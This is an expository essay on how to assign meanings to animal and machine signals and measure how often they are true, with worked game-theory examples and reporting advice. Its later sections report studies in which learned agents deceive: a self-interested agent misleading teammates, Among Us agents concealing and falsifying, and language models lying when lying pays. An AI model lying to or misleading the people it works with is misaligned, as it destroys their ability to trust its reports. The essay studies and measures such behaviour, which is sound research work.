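Birch tests the proposal on the Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised in 1991. It is named after the Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded soldier as he himself lay dying. A sender is either needy or healthy, and loses c if it signals. A donor loses d if it gives the sender water. A needy sender gains a from the water, and a healthy one gains a smaller amount, b. The sender and donor are relatives, so each counts the other's gains and losses at a fraction r of its own.

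In what Birch calls the classic separating equilibrium, senders signal only when needy, and donors give only in response to a signal. A needy sender gains a from a donation, loses c by signalling, and counts its relative's loss as rd, so it signals only if a ≥ c + rd. A healthy sender would gain b, so it refrains only if b ≤ c + rd. If c is small enough that b exceeds c + rd, healthy senders have a reason to signal too. The population can then settle at a hybrid equilibrium, where needy senders always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and donors respond to only some signals and never give without one.

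Suppose that a = 0.9, b = 0.6, c = 0.2, d = 0.4 and r = 0.5, and that half the senders are needy. Donors are indifferent between giving and refusing when two-thirds of signals come from needy senders, which happens if healthy senders signal half the time.

| Sender | Number | Signal | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needy | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Healthy | 50 | 25 | 25 |

This game has no separating equilibrium, but raising the cost of the signal from 0.2 to 0.4 would create the classic one, in which only needy senders signal. An unorthodox separating equilibrium, in which only healthy senders signal and donors give to the silent, would require conditions that Birch considers biologically implausible. With these benefits, relatedness (r) would have to exceed 0.8, whereas full siblings have an r of 0.5. The classic equilibrium is therefore the nearest to this game, so the signal means "I am needy".

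Under this codebook, 50 of the 75 signals (two-thirds) are true. On Skyrms's account all 75 are true, but only because the signal rules out neither state and so means only "needy or healthy". Birch does not calculate these rates, but they follow from the sender's rule. If silence counts as a signal that means "healthy", 75 of 100 signals are true.

The truth rate at the hybrid equilibrium is two-thirds because donors are indifferent only if the share of signals that come from needy senders is (d/r − b)/(a − b), which doesn't depend on the cost of the signal or the proportion of needy senders. The truth rate can stay the same even when receivers act on a signal much less often. If the signal cost 0.1 instead of 0.2, for example, the truth rate would still be two-thirds, but donors would respond to a quarter of signals instead of half.

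### What counts as nearest

Birch admits that "nearest" is ambiguous. It could mean the equilibrium that requires the smallest change in the population's strategies, the one the population could reach soonest, or the one whose basin of attraction is closest. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population would evolve to a given equilibrium. Where these measures disagree, he thinks the most principled answer is that no equilibrium is definitely nearest. If a game has no separating equilibrium, the observer must look for the smallest change to the game that would create one, but it is unclear how to compare a change in the cost of a signal with a change in kinship.

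Some games have too few signals to give each state its own. Birch imagines 100 states and 99 signals, where 98 signals each identify one state and the last covers the remaining two. Adding a signal would make it possible to distinguish those two states, but nothing determines which of them the new signal would stand for. His account therefore implies that there is no determinate content, even though the code is nearly perfect.

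Treating the two leftover states as one brings back the partition problem. If an observer counts leopards and cheetahs as a single state, "large cat", the vervets may already be at a separating equilibrium, and calls at cheetahs are true, but those calls may be false if the observer counts the two separately. Birch suggests merging states that always have the same payoffs, but notes that real payoffs depend on very fine details of the environment, so few natural populations would come close to a separating equilibrium under that definition.

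Skyrms and Barrett raise a harder case, with three equally likely states, three signals, and agents whose interests coincide. Senders use signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3 they use signal 2 49 per cent of the time and signal 3 51 per cent of the time. Receivers treat signal 1 as meaning state 1 slightly more often than they treat it as meaning state 2. The nearest separating equilibrium pairs signal 2 with state 2. On Birch's account, signal 2 therefore means state 2, although senders never use it in that state, and only about half of all signals sent are true. If the senders' habits shifted by two percentage points, signal 3 would mean state 2 instead. Skyrms and Barrett would say that signal 1 means "state 1 or state 2" and that the other two both mean "state 3", so every signal is true. Their answer is more plausible, because nobody in this population is misusing a signal.

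### Functional content

Shea and colleagues ask what actually keeps a signal in use, so they don't need to choose a hypothetical equilibrium. As in Millikan's theory, the vervets' snake call means "snake" because the response helps when a snake is present, even if most calls are false alarms. For a signal to have functional content, a selection process, which may be learning, must keep the population at an equilibrium. Receivers must also respond to the signal differently from at least one other signal.

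The appendix to their paper gives a recipe for calculating the content of a signal M.

1. Find the action that would give the receiver the highest average payoff if it ignored all signals. The average payoffs from this action are the two agents' baselines, B_r for the receiver and B_s for the sender.
2. For each state in which senders use M, calculate both agents' average payoffs given how the receiver responds to M. Keep the state only if both payoffs exceed the baselines.
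3. For each action that the receiver takes on M, find how far each agent's payoff in that state exceeds its baseline, and take the smaller of the two gains. Average these gains over the receiver's actions.
4. Multiply the result by the probability of the state given M, then divide by the total for all states so that the weights add up to 1.

For a state s that passes the second step, the weight before the final division is

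x(s) = P(s | M) · Σ ρ(a | M) · min[u_r(s, a) − B_r, u_s(s, a) − B_s],

summed over the receiver's actions a. The assigned meaning is the set of states with positive weight. If senders and receivers belong to separate populations, the observer first rescales the payoffs so that each side's highest is 1.

The recipe gives a sensible result for Skyrms's half-truth game, where the receiver hedges between two states. Both agents do better than their baselines in both states, so the message means "state 1 or state 2" and is true. Under the response reading, every use of the message was false.

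Another example from Shea and colleagues shows how sensitive the recipe is. In it, the sender and receiver always get the same payoff, and the three states are equally likely.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

With only two signals, the agents do best by using M1 in states 1 and 2, with action 1 as the response, and M2 in state 3, with action 3 as the response. Without signals, action 3 would give the best average payoff, so the baseline is 4. M1 leads to a payoff of 7 in state 1 but 4 in state 2, which only equals the baseline. M1 therefore means "state 1", and it is false whenever the sender uses it in state 2.

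By Shea and colleagues' own definition, a third of all signals in this example are false, although neither agent could do better. Yet they say that their later courtship example is the first of their cases in which a signal is sometimes false. If action 1 had a payoff of 4.1 in state 2, M1 would mean "state 1 or state 2" and every signal would be true. The weights would be 0.97 for state 1 and 0.03 for state 2, so reporting only the set of states would hide how little state 2 matters.

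### A courtship display that is false half the time

In the courtship example, males are of high or low quality. All of them want to mate, but females gain only from mating with high-quality males. Mating gives the male a payoff of 2 and the female a payoff of 2 if he is of high quality and 0 if he is not. If she refuses, each gets 1. Males can also make a display, which lowers a high-quality male's payoff by ¼ and a low-quality male's by ½.

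At the equilibrium that Shea and colleagues describe, high-quality males always display, and low-quality males display often enough to account for half of all displays. Females accept half of the males who display and no others. A female who ignored displays would do best to refuse every male, so both baselines are 1.

| Displaying male | Female's average payoff | Male's average payoff after the cost |
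|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Low quality | 0.5 | 1 |

The male and female both gain only when he is of high quality, so the display means "high quality" and is false half the time. Shea and colleagues call a false signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Of 100 displays, 50 are true, 25 deceive a female, and 25 are only attempted deception because the female refuses. Not displaying has no functional content, because neither side does better than its baseline, so it isn't counted in the truth rate.

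Costly signals can pose a problem for the recipe, as in the Philip Sidney game. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed in 1997 that at some of the game's separating equilibria, both sides are worse off than without signalling. No state then exceeds the baselines, so the signal has no functional content and no truth rate, even though it identifies needy senders perfectly. On Birch's account, all these signals are true. Shea and colleagues consider either accepting this consequence or comparing the equilibrium with nearby patterns of behaviour instead of with no signalling, but they do not settle on either.

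A further problem arises in a game where the sender's and receiver's interests diverge within each signal. The game has four equally likely states, and a safe action gives both agents 2 in every state. The sender uses M1 in states 1 and 2. The receiver's response to M1 gives the sender 5 and the receiver 0 in state 1, and the reverse in state 2. M2 works the same way for states 3 and 4. Each agent averages 2.5, so both do better on average with signals than without them, but they never both gain in the same state.

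| How the observer assigns a meaning to M1 | Assigned meaning | Share of M1 signals that are true |
|---|---|---|
| States in which both agents gain | None | Undefined |
| States in which the sender gains | State 1 | 50% |
| States in which the receiver gains | State 2 | 50% |
| States 1 and 2 merged into one | State 1 or state 2 | 100% |

Merging the two states seems natural here because both agents benefit from knowing that one of them holds. But Shea and colleagues have no rule that merges them in this game without also making every code that pools states perfect.

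### Meaning from contexts of shared interest

Skyrms and Barrett also read a signal's meaning from an equilibrium, but they choose the equilibrium by looking at interests. They describe each occasion by the state and the context of the interaction. Keeping only the contexts in which sender and receiver want the same thing leaves a Lewis game, and a signal means what it conveys in that game. "Rolex" keeps its meaning even if most people who say it are selling fakes, because those sales don't count towards the meaning.

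An observer can tell from the payoffs alone whether interests coincide, so this test is not circular. It also explains when deception is possible. If the receiver can recognise a context of conflict, as with a known swindler, Skyrms and Barrett expect signals in that context to convey nothing. But the sender can exploit a meaning that honest uses maintain if the receiver can't tell the contexts apart.

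In their version of the firefly example, females of the genus *Photuris* prey on males of the genus *Photinus*. The flash means "receptive *Photinus* female", because only she and the male share an interest in his approach. Functional content gives the same answer, because senders gain both when a *Photinus* female is ready to mate and when a *Photuris* female is hungry, but the male gains only in the first case.

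The proposal doesn't apply if a signal has no contexts of shared interest. Even in contexts of shared interest, behaviour may be imperfect. For example, villagers who have heard too many false cries of "wolf" may respond slowly to an honest one. Skyrms and Barrett accept Birch's method as a supplement in such cases, provided that the ideal equilibrium is *close* to actual behaviour and not merely closer than any other. Artiga and colleagues report that Godfrey-Smith criticised both proposals in 2020 and argued that functional content deals better with falsehood.

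To show how lying could develop, Skyrms and Barrett simulated a behaviour that B. C. Wheeler had reported in capuchin monkeys in 2009. Subordinate monkeys gave predator alarms near pieces of banana when no predator was there. Nearby dominant monkeys fled about 40 per cent of the time, which often let the caller grab the food.

In the first stage of the simulation, a sender and a receiver learn by drawing balls from urns, until one signal reliably means "predator" and the other "no predator". In the second stage, the sender gains a module that detects a safe chance to steal. The module can let the ordinary signal through or replace it with the alarm. Such chances arise in a quarter of rounds. The module usually learned to lie, and its lies succeeded in about 90 per cent of those rounds. The receiver still acted correctly in just under three-quarters of all rounds, nearly the most it could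 achieve.

If the sender lies at every chance, 100 rounds contain 50 true alarms, 25 false ones and 25 true signals of "no predator". Two-thirds of alarms are then true, so a receiver that flees is right more often than wrong. Skyrms and Barrett report that much more frequent lying eventually destroys the signals' meanings. The simulation shows that agents can learn when to send a false alarm without losing the code, but not that they would invent lying, because the programmers built the option of sending a false alarm into the module.

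### False signals and deceptive ones

A codebook determines whether a signal is false, but researchers disagree about what makes a signal deceptive. On the traditional definition, a deceiver intends to cause a false belief. Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, note that this excludes fireflies and butterflies, which have simply evolved to mislead. Many researchers therefore use a broader definition, "functional deception", that does not require intention. Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's version of it and two later alternatives are seriously flawed.

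Mimicry is the difficult case because a mimic's flash no longer misinforms males that have adapted to it. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* cites Fallis and Lewis among those willing to accept that the flash is then no longer deceptive. But in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), Fallis and Lewis propose a new account of propositional content to explain how mimicry does mislead the receiver.

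Whether deception requires harm is also contested. Artiga and colleagues describe an example from Birch (2019), in which adult pied babblers use a call that means "food" to lure young birds away from predators. Under Shea and colleagues' definition, the call is false but not deceptive, because the young benefit. Birch objects to definitions of deception that exclude such white lies. An observer who only wants a truth rate can ignore this dispute, since the call counts as false either way.

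### Robots that learned not to shine near food

Experiments with evolving robots show how much calling a signal "deceptive" depends on the meaning assigned to it. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could emit blue light, which the others could see. A small neural network controlled each robot's movements and light, and the network's weights evolved through selection and mutation over 500 generations.

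Floreano and colleagues varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best colonies or the best individuals. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times. When identical robots evolved under selection between colonies, they developed two opposite codes. In 12 runs they emitted blue light near the food and were attracted to blue light. In the other 8 they emitted it near the poison, and in 7 of those they avoided the light. The food code led to better foraging, with an average score of 260 against 197, but over the last 200 generations no colony changed from one code to the other.

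When unrelated robots evolved under selection between individuals, they tended to emit light far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs they were attracted to blue light. These colonies gathered less food than colonies whose lights Floreano and colleagues had disabled. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot at the food could benefit from keeping others away. Floreano and colleagues called the strategy deceptive.

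Floreano and colleagues measured where the robots emitted light, how others moved in response, and how much food the robots gathered. Calling a signal false requires a further assumption, that blue light means "food here". The robots' attraction to the light supports this meaning, as does the history the researchers suggest. In that history, early robots emitted light at random but gathered at the food, so most of the light was there and approaching it helped robots find food.

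Accounts based on shared interests give less support to the meaning "food here". A robot that lit up beside the food attracted competitors, so sender and receiver probably did not both gain from the signal. Colonies of identical robots did share interests, but they produced two opposite codes, and choosing one of them to supply the meaning would be arbitrary. Under the code in which blue light meant "poison here", a robot's signal near the poison would be true.

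Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, measured how well the direction of the strongest blue light predicted the direction of the food among the unrelated robots, on a scale from 0 to 1. This index rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, then fell as robots learned to emit less light, especially near the food, but it never reached zero. Once blue light carried little information, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by emitting it near the food and selection against doing so weakened.

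The robots' attraction to blue light also weakened but persisted, and Mitri and colleagues' figures help to explain why. In the last ten generations, robots near the food had their lights on about 12 per cent of the time, and the concentration of robots there was 0.83. If this means 83 per cent of robots were near the food, most of the light probably still came from there. Even if the other 17 per cent had their lights on half the time, as all robots did at the start, the food area would have produced 54 per cent of the light (0.83 × 0.12, compared with 0.17 × 0.5).

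A codebook in which blue means "food here" would therefore count more than half of these signals as true, although each robot was less likely to shine at the food than elsewhere. On the raised-probability reading, the light would mean "not at the food", because a lit robot is less likely than the average robot to be there. Mitri and colleagues describe the robots as suppressing or concealing information. That description fits the results better than deception does, because a robot that turns off its light at the food has not signalled anything false. National Geographic's headline, *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, makes the stronger claim of deception.

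### Fixing the codebook before interests conflict

The robot experiments lacked a period in which the same agents shared interests and established a code. An experimenter who controls the rewards can create one, much as Skyrms and Barrett did with their two-stage simulation:

1. Train the agents with a shared reward until they coordinate well and interventions confirm that receivers benefit from listening.
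2. Infer a codebook from part of the record, test it on another part, and save copies of the agents.
3. Change the rewards so that interests sometimes conflict, and score new signals by the old codebook.
4. Continue training other copies with the shared reward, to measure how much the code changes without any conflict.

The fourth step matters because a code may drift even when nobody benefits from misleading anyone, as English words seem to do in reward-trained language models. If the old codebook fits 95 per cent of signals in the copies that still share a reward and 70 per cent in the others, only the 25-point difference is evidence that conflict had an effect.

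The main objection is that the meaning may have changed after the experimenter assigned it. We cannot tell from the sexton's signals alone whether he has begun to lie or he and Revere have changed codes, but Revere's responses help us tell which.

| Sexton's signals | Revere's responses | Right place defended | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | Old code | Always | The meanings are unchanged |
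| Swapped | Old code | Never | The sexton's signals are false |
| Old code | Swapped | Never | Revere misreads or distrusts true signals |
| Swapped | Swapped | Always | The two have changed their code |

The last row is less certain when interests conflict, because the sender may soon have a reason to switch back, as in Ohsawa's one-bit game. The experimenter should therefore check whether the pattern lasts.

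A better test is to mix in rounds with the shared reward without telling the receiver which kind of round it is in, so that it has to respond to a given signal the same way in both kinds. If the old signals still produce the right actions in the shared-reward rounds, the receiver is still using the old code, and a sender that departs from that code in the other rounds is sending false signals. If the receiver could recognise the rounds of conflict, the pair might use a separate code for each kind of round, and success in the shared-reward rounds would be much weaker evidence that the old code still applied in the rounds of conflict.

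The experimenter can also use the saved copies as a check, pairing the current sender with the old receiver and the current receiver with the old sender in the shared-reward game. If both pairs succeed, neither agent has lost the old code. If both pairs fail while the two current agents succeed together, the code has changed, and the experimenter needs a new codebook before calling any message false.

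Receivers may also respond to a signal less and less without adopting another code for it. The experimenter should therefore report the truth rate together with a measure of how strongly receivers still respond, and stop scoring when they no longer respond.

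## How the choice of meaning changes the measured truth rate

Two observers who agree on what happened in every round can still report very different truth rates if they assign different meanings to the signals. The small record below, invented for illustration, shows how large the difference can be. A sender gives signal A or B to monkeys on the ground. When they receive A, they climb a tree, which is the best action only if a leopard is near. When they receive B, they stay on the ground, which is best if no predator is near or if there is an eagle, which could snatch them from the treetops.

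| State | Rounds | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Eagle | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Empty | 700 | 60 | 640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

### One record, five truth rates

Both signals occur in all three states, so neither can be false on the excluded-states reading. The most probable state is "leopard" given A and "empty" given B. The raised-probability reading compares how often each state occurs with a signal to how often it occurs in the whole record. Leopards appear in 20 per cent of all rounds but 60 per cent of those with A, and eagles appear in 10 per cent of all rounds but 20 per cent of those with A, so A means "leopard or eagle". B raises only the probability of "empty", from 70 to 91 per cent. On the response reading, each signal's meaning depends on what the monkeys do. Finally, an experimenter might have stipulated before training that A means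 "empty" and B means "leopard", and the agents might then have settled on a code of their own.

| Way of assigning a meaning | A means | B means | True signals | Truth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded-states reading | Leopard, eagle or empty | Leopard, eagle or empty | 300 + 700 | 100% |
| Raised-probability reading | Leopard or eagle | Empty | 240 + 640 | 88% |
| Response reading | Leopard | Eagle or empty | 180 + 680 | 86% |
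| Most-probable-state reading | Leopard | Empty | 180 + 640 | 82% |
| Stipulated codebook | Empty | Leopard | 60 + 20 | 8% |

The three readings between the extremes give the same result for 900 of the rounds. Under all three, A is true with a leopard and B is true when the area is empty, which gives 820 true signals, and the reverse pairings are false, which gives 80. The readings differ only on the 100 eagle rounds. The raised-probability reading adds the 60 eagle rounds with A to the true signals, the response reading adds the 40 with B, and the most-probable-state reading adds neither. Defending one of these rates over the others therefore requires defending how it treats the eagle rounds.

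More data would not close the gap between the readings either. With 1,000 rounds, the 95 per cent margin of error on a rate of 82 per cent is about 2.4 points. A million rounds would cut it to less than a tenth of a point, but the rates under different readings would still be up to 6 points apart.

The measured truth rate depends on the list of states as much as on the reading. If the observer logs leopards and eagles together as "predator", the most-probable-state reading gives a rate of 88 per cent instead of 82. If he logs eagles and empty rounds together as "no leopard", it gives 86.

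If both agents earn 1 for the best action and 0 otherwise, Birch's nearest separating equilibrium and Shea and colleagues' functional content give the signals the same meanings here as the response reading. Eagle and empty rounds then have the same payoffs, so Birch would merge them, and in the nearest separating equilibrium A is sent for leopards and B for everything else. For functional content, the baseline is the payoff from always staying down, which is 0.8. After A, the payoff exceeds this baseline only in leopard rounds, and after B, only in eagle and empty rounds.

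That agreement supports the 86 per cent figure less than it seems to, because all three methods use the same payoffs. If receivers always take their usual action, the truth rate on the response reading is the same measurement as their success rate, so an experimenter who reports 86 per cent for both has reported one result twice.

### Readings that rank senders in opposite orders

An observer may care more about which of several senders is more truthful than about the exact rate. Suppose two more senders face the same 200 leopards, 100 eagles and 700 empty rounds, and receivers respond to A and B as before.

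| State | Sender 1: A | Sender 1: B | Sender 2: A | Sender 2: B | Sender 3: A | Sender 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 180 | 20 | 170 | 30 | 165 | 35 |
| Eagle | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Empty | 60 | 640 | 10 | 690 | 35 | 665 |

| Reading | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Sender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-probable-state | 82% | 86% | 83% |
| Raised-probability | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Response | 86% | 94% | 89% |

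Sender 1 is the least truthful of the three on the most-probable-state reading and the most truthful on the raised-probability reading.

Sender 2's rank under the raised-probability reading depends on an exact tie. Eagles account for 20 of its 200 uses of A and 80 of its 800 uses of B, both 10 per cent, the same as in the whole record. Neither signal makes an eagle more probable, so both count as false whenever there is one. If a single eagle round moved from A to B, B would raise the probability of an eagle very slightly. B would then mean "eagle or empty", and the truth rate would rise from 86 to 94.1 per cent. Moving one eagle round from B to A instead would give a rate of 88.1 per cent, just above sender 1's. Because one round can change the ranking, it doesn't support any conclusion about honesty.

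Sender 3's codebook would change only if at least 18 of its eagle rounds moved from A to B, so the reversal between senders 1 and 3 doesn't depend on a tie. Under each reading, the two senders differ by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 rounds. With 100,000 rounds in the same proportions, both differences would be well outside the margin of error, and the more truthful sender would still depend on the reading.

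The two reversals also differ in that senders 1 and 3 share a codebook under each reading, while the raised-probability reading gives senders 1 and 2 different ones. Scoring sender 2 by sender 1's codebook, in which A means "leopard or eagle", gives both senders 88 per cent. An observer who compares senders should therefore check whether a difference comes from their behaviour or from the codebooks.

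### What a sender scores by chance

A sender that sends B in all 1,000 rounds gives receivers no information. On the most-probable-state reading, B still means "empty", and 70 per cent of the sender's signals are true. On the response reading, the rate would be 80 per cent if the observer forgot to check that receivers respond to the signal. Only the raised-probability reading gives no rate, because a signal that never varies cannot make any state more probable.

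An observer can estimate how much of a truth rate comes from luck and common states by shuffling the signals among the rounds at random and scoring them again. If the codebook stays fixed, the expected rate is simple to calculate. On the most-probable-state reading, sender 1's shuffled signals would be true in 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 55 per cent of rounds. A, sent in 30 per cent of rounds, would coincide with a leopard 20 per cent of the time, and B, sent in the other 70 per cent, would coincide with an empty area 70 per cent of the time.

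| Codebook | Sender 1 | Sender 1 shuffled | Sender 2 | Sender 2 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-probable-state | 82% | 55% | 86% | 60% |
| Raised-probability | 88% | 58% | 86% | 60% |
| Response | 86% | 62% | 94% | 68% |
| Stipulated | 8% | 35% | 4% | 30% |

The last row shows that sender 1's 8 per cent is much worse than chance, since signals unrelated to the states would be true 35 per cent of the time by the stipulated codebook. A careless sender would not do that badly. The result suggests that sender 1 uses a different code or systematically misleads receivers who rely on the stipulated one.

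If the observer inferred the codebook from the record, he should infer it again after each shuffle. Lazaridou and colleagues in effect do this when they compare purity with the score for randomly permuted symbols. Inferring the codebook again can change the baseline a lot. After a shuffle, about 70 per cent of sender 1's A rounds are empty, so both signals mean "empty" on the most-probable-state reading. The baseline is then 70 per cent instead of 55.

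Which sender ranks higher also depends on how the observer uses the baseline. On the most-probable-state reading, sender 1 is 27 points above its fixed-codebook baseline and sender 2 is 26 points above, so sender 1 is ahead by subtraction. As a share of the possible improvement, sender 1 achieved 27 out of 45 points (60%) and sender 2 achieved 26 out of 40 (65%), so sender 2 is ahead again. An observer who publishes both the rate and the baseline lets readers make either comparison.

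### Fitting and scoring on the same rounds

If an observer infers a codebook from a set of rounds and then scores the same rounds, the measured truth rate partly reflects how the observer chose the meanings. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a sender picks its signals at random from a large vocabulary. The signals carry no information, so any codebook should be right half the time. But if the observer assigns each signal the state that happened to accompany it most often, chance imbalances raise the measured truth rate.

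| Uses of each signal | Average truth rate on the same rounds | Average truth rate on new rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |

In ten uses, the more frequent state occurs 6.23 times on average, which gives the 62 per cent. The effect is negligible for sender 1, which used two signals hundreds of times each, but serious for agents that send strings. The agents that Lipinski and colleagues trained had over 17,000 possible messages, so even a long log could contain many strings that occurred only once or twice.

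The remedy is to infer the codebook from one part of the log and score another part. The observer should split the log by whole games. Messages within a game are often related, so splitting by single messages would leak information from one part into the other. Some strings in the second part will have no entry in the codebook. The observer should report their share, because a codebook that covers a tenth of the messages can be very accurate about that tenth. Tuning a threshold requires a third part of the log.

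Repeated random divisions also reveal fragile codebooks. When an observer divides sender 2's record in half many times, its eagle rounds will shift the raised-probability reading towards A in some divisions and towards B in others. The truth rate on the other half will then tend to be near 88 or near 94 per cent, which shows that the single figure of 86 arose only because of the tie.

### One codebook for all senders, or one each

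In a hypothetical example, ten senders each send 100 signals about two equally likely states, and each follows its own code without error. Nine use A for the first state and B for the second, and the tenth does the reverse. An observer who pools their logs will assign A and B the meanings that most senders use, and find that 90 per cent of the signals are true. With a separate codebook for each sender, the rate is 100 per cent. The pooled rate would also be 90 per cent if all ten senders shared a code and each made a mistake one time in ten. Calculating the rate for each sender under the pooled meanings would distinguish the two cases, because in the first case nine senders would score 100 per cent and the tenth would score zero.

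Separate codebooks have the opposite fault. If the tenth sender is exploiting receivers who know only the majority's code, a codebook inferred from that sender's signals will still count all its signals as true. As with the sexton's swapped signals, the observer has to look at how receivers respond to this particular sender.

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) faced this choice with real agents in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained six neural-network agents to explore a grid together while exchanging vectors, and rewarded them for each cell visited for the first time. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one, which learned to maximise its own reward while the others' networks stayed fixed. To read the messages, they trained an interpreter on the cooperative agents' vectors to reconstruct what the sender had observed, and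 applied it to the self-interested agent's vectors too.

The interpreter reconstructed the cooperative agents' observations much more accurately than the self-interested agent's. In their main text, Blumenkamp and Prorok infer that the self-interested agent encodes its observations differently. In an appendix, they go further and call its messages false. That judgment depends on whose messages trained the interpreter. An interpreter trained on the self-interested agent's messages might have recovered its observations accurately, and the same messages would then have counted as true.

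In this experiment, the cooperative agents' code was the right standard because the receivers were still using it. When the self-interested agent could send messages, it earned 103.7 on average and its teammates earned 45.6. When it could not, it earned 45.5 and they earned 58.6. The teammates' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered also became wrong when the self-interested agent communicated.

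Blumenkamp and Prorok then let the teammates continue training alongside the self-interested agent. The teammates' average recovered to 60.8, and the self-interested agent's fell to 32.9. After that, it was harder to justify using the old interpreter as a codebook, because the receivers had changed how they responded.

### Which signals to count

A truth rate also depends on which signals the observer includes. In sender 1's record, the observer could exclude A by treating it as a command to climb, or B by treating it as only the absence of a warning.

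| Signals counted | Most-probable-state | Raised-probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| B only, because A is a command | 91% | 91% | 97% |
| A only, because B is the absence of a warning | 60% | 80% | 60% |

These choices change the rate far more than the choice between the three readings did. Including signals that receivers ignore has a similar effect. Suppose the sender gives a third signal, C, in 500 additional rounds with the same mix of states, and no receiver responds to it. On the most-probable-state reading, C means "empty" and is true in 350 of those rounds, so the overall rate falls from 82 to 78 per cent, although no receiver is worse informed than before.

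Leaving out commands can remove the messages that a deception researcher wants to examine. In their Among Us games, Milkowski and Weninger found that concealment, falsification and equivocation all correlated most strongly with directives. They conclude that agents tend to deceive while continuing to talk about tasks. A strong correlation is not surprising, since nearly everything these agents said was a directive. But a truth rate based only on explicit claims would miss most of the speech in which the agents misled each other.

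Bhandary and colleagues report lie rates of 44 and 65 per cent. These are shares of declarations, so an agent that attacks without declaring anything does not affect them. A shuffle that pairs declarations with actions from unrelated turns would help here too. If these pairs also failed to match 44 per cent of the time, the declarations would carry no information about the agents' plans.

Denominators can also be too small. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares how often language models lie when lying is merely useful with how often they lie when instructed to. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9.38 per cent of the time without instructions and 87.50 per cent with them, which is consistent with 6 and 56 lies out of 64. The paper also reports how often lies succeeded and how often they were detected, and warns that these rates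 are unstable when there are few lies. If three of six lies succeeded, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from 12 to 88 per cent.

### Comparisons on real agents

No published study seems to score the same log of learned signals under several of these readings and compare the truth rates, though the relevant work is scattered across several fields. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) sorts the measures used in research on learned signals into four groups, none of which is a truth rate: task reward, the information in messages, analysis of the networks' internal vectors, and similarity. It also notes that deception is hard to recognise in symbolic languages. In January 2026, Vanderplaetse and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet studied the interpretation of such messages extensively.

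For learned signals, the closest comparison comes from Lowe and colleagues, who applied measures of signalling and measures of listening to the same agents. They surveyed the measures then in use and found only one designed to detect listening. They recommend using several measures together because none is sufficient alone.

The closest study that scores the same messages in two ways used human participants. In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007) ran an experiment with 285 pairs of people. The sender in each pair knew which of two options would pay the receiver more, and sent a plain-language message naming one of them before the receiver chose. The sender always earned more if the receiver picked the option that paid the receiver less. Sutter recorded whether each message was false, and also asked senders which option they expected the receiver to pick.

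| Sender's gain if the receiver picks the worse option | Receiver's loss | False messages | Senders who expected the receiver to pick the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €1 | 44% | 67% |
| €1 | €10 | 35% | 61% |
| €10 | €10 | 59% | 89% |

Sutter counts everyone in the last column as intending to deceive. Most of the difference between the columns comes from senders who told the truth but expected not to be believed. Some of them may have refused to lie, whatever they expected. To check, Sutter filmed teams discussing what to send, and found that the vast majority of teams that sent the true message intended to deceive.

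The two scores put the three payoff conditions in the same order but differ by 23 to 30 points. Receivers followed the message in 67 to 75 per cent of cases, so the response reading would give each message its plain English meaning and reproduce the column of false messages. The other column measures what senders were trying to achieve, not whether their messages were true under a second codebook. Since most receivers took messages at face value, many senders who tried to deceive with the truth probably failed.

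*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) presents a model in which truth and accurate belief can move in opposite directions even when the receiver is fully rational. The sender, such as a manager reporting to investors, benefits if the receiver believes that some value is high. The official language is imperfect, so the report it prescribes equals the value plus a random error, which the sender can see. The sender faces a lying penalty that grows with the distance between the actual report and the prescribed one, and a deception penalty that grows with the error in the receiver's belief.

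Suppose that the sender knows the value exactly, that the value and the language's error vary equally (a variance of 1 each), and that the lying penalty has a weight of 1. Bertomeu and Cheynel's equilibrium formulas then give these results:

| Weight of the deception penalty | Average exaggeration | Variation in the true value that the receiver can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 72% |

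Without a deception penalty, every report is exactly 0.5 too high when read in the official language, so none is true. The receiver expects this and subtracts 0.5, so the exaggeration does not mislead the receiver. With the penalty, reports depart further from the official language on average, but the receiver learns more because the sender filters out part of the language's error. A truth rate based on the official language would not reflect this improvement, which is a reason to report the accuracy of receivers' beliefs or actions separately.

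### How to report a truth rate

A reader can interpret a truth rate only if the observer also publishes the following:

- **The codebook, the list of states and their source.** It matters whether the meanings come from the experimenter, from senders' use or from receivers' responses, and also which agents and which period of training supplied the data.
- **Separate data for inference and scoring.** The results should include the share of signals for which the codebook has no entry.
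- **A chance baseline.** The observer should obtain it by putting shuffled signals through the same procedure, including the inference of the codebook if he inferred it.
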